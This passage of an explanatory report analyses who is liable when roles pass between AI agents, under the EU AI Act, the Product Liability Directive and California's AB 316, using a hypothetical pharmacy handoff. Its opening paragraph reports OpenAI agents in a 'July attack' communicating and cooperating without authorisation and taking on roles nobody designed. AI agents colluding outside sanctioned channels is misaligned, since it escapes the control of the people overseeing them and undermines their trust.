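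The third topic matters most for roles that nobody designed. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents when given an official tool for it, and believes that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of that training. Its later review found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the model's training runs. Nobody at OpenAI appointed a coordinator or a recruiter, but the company's training probably made its agents more likely to take on such roles. An investigator would need the training records as well as the July logs to trace that influence.

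## How EU and California law assign responsibility for what agents do

OpenAI ran every agent in the July attack, so there was only one company to pursue. When a role passes between different companies' agents, a court or regulator has to decide which company is responsible for the result. In the EU, the AI Act determines what records the companies must keep, and the revised Product Liability Directive determines whom an injured person can sue. California's much shorter law, Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), stops companies from blaming the AI itself.

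Suppose an online pharmacy has built its own team of agents. One prepares orders, and a checker compares each order with the customer's other medicines and blocks dangerous combinations. One afternoon the checker is overloaded. The orchestrator hires an agent from another company, the supplier, under an existing contract, and moves the checker role to it:

| Time | Pharmacy's log | Supplier's log |
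|---|---|---|
| 14:05:10 | Orchestrator to supplier's agent: take the checker role | |
| 14:05:11 | In-house checker stops | |
| 14:05:30 | Ibuprofen order released to a customer who takes warfarin | |
| 14:05:40 | | Request received, checking starts |

Warfarin thins the blood, and taking ibuprofen with it can cause serious bleeding. The customer ends up in hospital. If the two companies' clocks agree, no agent was checking orders for 29 seconds, and the dangerous order went out during that time.

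### What the AI Act requires firms to record

The Act's logging rules cover only *high-risk* systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. Checking payments to suppliers isn't a listed use, so the company in the payment example probably has no logging duty under the Act. The pharmacy probably does. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a medical device, and most such software needs an outside assessment.

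Splitting the work among several agents is unlikely to avoid these rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk category to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, or that help firms monitor the system once it is in use. Article 12 doesn't mention roles, delegations or the principal behind an action. It might still cover the pharmacy's handoff, since bringing in an outside checker is arguably a substantial modification, but a log could meet that requirement without showing when the role moved or on whose authority.

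The Act sets stricter logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no similar list for agents that exchange roles, so the pharmacy has to work out for itself what to record. Such a list could have included the start and end of each role and the name of whoever assigned it.

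Providers and deployers must both keep the logs. A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* contains the same rule for deployers. Both duties cover only the logs under the firm's control. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a summary from the Commission's help site, deployers must also tell providers and authorities about risks and incidents.

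### Later dates and exceptions

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, which would include the pharmacy's checker. Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

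A supplier that lawfully sells the first copy of a high-risk agent before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Agents built on language models change often, so many will probably lose this exemption fairly soon. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not significantly changed.

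The Commission may also reduce these duties. By August 2027 it must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit parts of the AI Act, including Articles 12, 19 and 25, for those products. The logging rules for medical software could therefore become narrower.

The rules for factory robots are moving into machinery law. The European Union amendments require the Commission to add AI safety requirements to that law by August 2028, and these must reflect Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act. They don't have to reflect Article 25, which covers changes of provider, although machinery law already treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer.

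### When a legal role moves with an agent's role

Firms can change legal roles too. Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on the system, though a contract may allocate the duties differently.
2. It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
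3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and providing technical access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

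For the pharmacy, the third way matters most. A system's intended purpose is whatever its provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the supplier markets its agent for checking documents in general, the orchestrator's message gives it a new purpose, and the pharmacy may have become the provider of another company's agent within seconds. The log duties depend on how the supplier described its product:

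| Supplier markets its agent for | Provider after the handoff | Supplier's duty to keep logs | Pharmacy's duty to keep logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking medicines | Supplier | Logs it controls, as provider | Logs it controls, as deployer |
| Checking documents in general | Pharmacy | None under Article 19 | Logs it controls, as provider and deployer |
| Checking documents, with high-risk uses ruled out | Pharmacy | None under Article 19, and no duty to cooperate as former provider | Logs it controls, as provider and deployer |

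Regardless of the supplier's marketing, the pharmacy must also keep the logs of the team of agents it built. But the most important entry in the case, which records when the request arrived, is on the supplier's servers. If the pharmacy has become the provider, Article 19 no longer requires the supplier to keep that entry, and the pharmacy doesn't control it. On a plain reading, the logging rules then don't require any firm to keep it.

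A contract can close this gap. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. Since the 2026 amendments, firms that breach this rule or the duty to cooperate risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An orchestrator that picks a supplier during a run can't negotiate such an agreement, so the pharmacy should let it choose only from suppliers that have already signed one.

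It is less clear whether the handoff substantially modifies the pharmacy's own system. A change counts as substantial if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the pharmacy's assessment covered and tested swapping checkers, the handoff is probably ordinary operation. If not, hiring an untested outside checker could mean the pharmacy needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

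### Claiming compensation in the EU

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives the customer a right to compensation, which the AI Act does not. It applies to products that firms put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

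The new Directive settles that point by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a distant server, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability doesn't depend on fault, but the customer normally has to prove that the product was defective, that the customer suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court also has to consider how the product can be expected to interact with other products connected to it, which makes it harder for the pharmacy to argue that its team was safe until an outside agent joined.

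Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exclusions for professional use. The company that lost $42,000 in the payment example would therefore have to rely on its contracts or on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

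The customer can sue the pharmacy as the manufacturer, because it built the team and put it into service. If the pharmacy had bought the whole team from a software vendor, the vendor would be the manufacturer, and the customer would need an ordinary negligence or contract claim against the pharmacy. The supplier can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If the supplier is based outside the EU, the customer can sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

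The supplier has a good defense, however, because a component maker isn't liable if the fault lies in the design of the product that uses the component. If the supplier's agent started work as soon as the request arrived, the defect was in how the pharmacy's orchestrator handed over the role. The 29 seconds therefore matter to the claim against the supplier. They hardly affect the claim against the pharmacy, which is responsible for its team's design and can't reduce what it owes the customer by blaming the supplier.

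The pharmacy might also object that it sold the customer a service, which the Directive doesn't cover as such. The customer would reply that the checking software failed, and software is a product. Courts have yet to decide how to distinguish products from services for teams of agents.

### When the customer can't find the fault

A customer in hospital can't know which agent was supposed to check the order. Under the Directive, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The order, the pharmacy's record of the warfarin and the hospital's notes should be enough here to get both companies' logs.

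The court must also presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them. It presumes that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it was ordered to produce;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

The Directive's preamble links these presumptions to logging by giving a product without legally required logging equipment as an example of breaking a safety rule. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a pharmacy whose agents can't keep logs could lose on the question of defect for that reason alone.

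If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. Bleeding after an unchecked combination of warfarin and ibuprofen is a good example of such damage. As a last resort, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that whatever the court would presume is likely. The preamble lists having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as a possible difficulty of this kind.

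These rules fit badly with the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. A customer has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, with a general limit of ten years after the product went on the market. A firm that lawfully deletes a log after seven months can't disclose it or use it to rebut a presumption, so early deletion is risky. Six months is too short for systems that can injure people, and a careful firm would keep its handoff records for at least as long as customers can sue.

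### California's ban on blaming the machine

AB 316, which California passed in 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company facing a suit like California's over the July 2026 incident therefore couldn't defend itself simply by saying that its agents had acted on their own.

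If the pharmacy were in California, the law would cover the pharmacy as a user and the supplier as a developer. It could also cover the company that made the underlying language model. The pharmacy couldn't defend itself by saying that its orchestrator hired the supplier on its own.

AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new right to sue. The customer still has to prove every part of a negligence or other claim. California has had strict liability for defective products since 1963, but litigants still dispute when software counts as a product. AB 316 also doesn't require anyone to keep logs, although parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant records from each other.

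Defendants may still present other evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. The pharmacy could therefore argue that the supplier was at fault because its agent held the checker role. The pharmacy could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what its orchestrator did. The law allows evidence about foreseeability, but this argument comes close to the forbidden defence. AB 316 thus leaves unresolved much of the case that worried Matthias, in which a machine fails in a way that nobody had reason to expect.

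A 1944 California case, *Ybarra v. Spangard*, might help a customer who can't tell which company was at fault. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had injured him. The state's Supreme Court allowed an inference of negligence against everyone who had controlled his body or the instruments during the treatment, and expected them to explain what had happened. The customer is in a similar position because only the two companies know how the role changed hands, but a court might not extend a rule about unconscious patients to software.

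### Dividing the loss between the firms

In the EU, firms liable for the same damage are liable *jointly and severally*, so the customer can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose the loss is €200,000 and the customer collects it all from the pharmacy. The Directive lets the pharmacy seek a contribution from any other liable firm, but national law determines how they divide the loss. The pharmacy might have waived this right in its contract, which the Directive expressly allows when a small company supplied the software component.

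In the settlement, the two companies will argue about the 29 seconds. As in the payment example, how they split the loss depends on when the role moves, which their contract should specify. If it moves when the orchestrator sends its message, the pharmacy can demand a share from the supplier. If it moves when the supplier confirms, the pharmacy would probably bear the whole loss.

In California negligence cases, each defendant may have to pay all of the customer's economic losses but only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Suppose the customer has $200,000 in medical costs and lost earnings and $300,000 in damages for pain and suffering, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the pharmacy and 40% on the supplier. The pharmacy may have to pay the full $200,000, but only $180,000 of the $300,000. If the supplier is bankrupt, the customer loses the other $120,000. Attribution can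 therefore affect what an injured person receives, as well as how firms settle with each other.

A supplier may try to divide responsibility in advance through its standard terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 terms of service and related documents from nine providers of AI coding tools. The documents treated an agent's behaviour as an extension of what its user wanted, however independently the agent had acted. Users generally owned the output and were responsible for checking it and ensuring it was lawful.

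The terms differed more on who pays for a claim. Cursor, Replit and JetBrains required users to cover certain losses or claims against the provider. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid. Those terms defined "Actions" to include the agent's operation of other software. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they had switched off or ignored its safety features.

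If the supplier used similar terms, the pharmacy would count as the user because its orchestrator hired the agent. The pharmacy might then pay the customer €200,000 and recover almost nothing. Such terms can't reduce what an injured customer may claim under the Directive, but they can greatly reduce what one firm recovers from another. Some national laws do limit unfair terms between businesses.

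The study is only a rough guide to the supplier's contract, because Treude examined published terms for coding tools, as they stood in February 2026, and not contracts negotiated between businesses. It still shows that a contract can simply make whoever uses the agent responsible for it, so that nobody has to trace anything. Treude doubts that this remains adequate as agents act more independently, and suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting an action, approving it, carrying it out and putting the result into use. The companies would then need to know which agent held which role at each stage.

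### Should firms simply pay?

The Directive's form of strict liability still requires a defect. Lawmakers could go further and make a firm pay for any injury that its team of agents causes. Germany already has a rule like this for cars. A car's keeper generally has to compensate people injured in its operation, even if nobody drove badly and the car had no defect.

The best argument for such a rule is that the customer, without knowing anything about agents, would only have to show that the pharmacy's system released the order and that the medicine caused the bleeding. The customer wouldn't have to identify one guilty party, which prosecutors had to do in the *Herald* manslaughter case. The pharmacy also couldn't benefit from poor records. Under a fault rule, confusion about who was the checker can defeat a claim, so a firm may gain by keeping its handoffs obscure. The pharmacy is also better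 placed than its customers to buy insurance, test its suppliers and redesign the handoff.

The main objection is that compensation doesn't fix what went wrong. If the pharmacy pays without finding out what happened, it may replace the supplier but keep the orchestrator that releases one checker before the next is ready. The same gap would then occur with the new supplier. Insurers, similarly, can't charge more for dangerous handoffs if they can't distinguish them from safe ones.

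Strict liability also works less well as more companies are involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish teams governed by one organisation, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Where one organisation governs every agent, the firm that pays for a fault can also fix it. In a shared environment, the pharmacy could pay for a fault in the supplier's agent that it cannot correct, and would need evidence to make the supplier correct it. In an open environment, it might not even be able to identify the supplier. Holding one firm strictly liable there could make it pay for strangers' faults, and some firms would respond by refusing to hire outside agents.

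These are good reasons to keep tracing what agents did, but the companies should do it instead of the customer, because the companies have the logs, wrote the contract and chose how the role would change hands. Under a strict rule, the customer would be paid first and the companies could argue about the 29 seconds afterwards. The pharmacy would also have a financial reason to record its handoffs properly, since it could recover the supplier's share only by proving when the supplier's agent became the checker.
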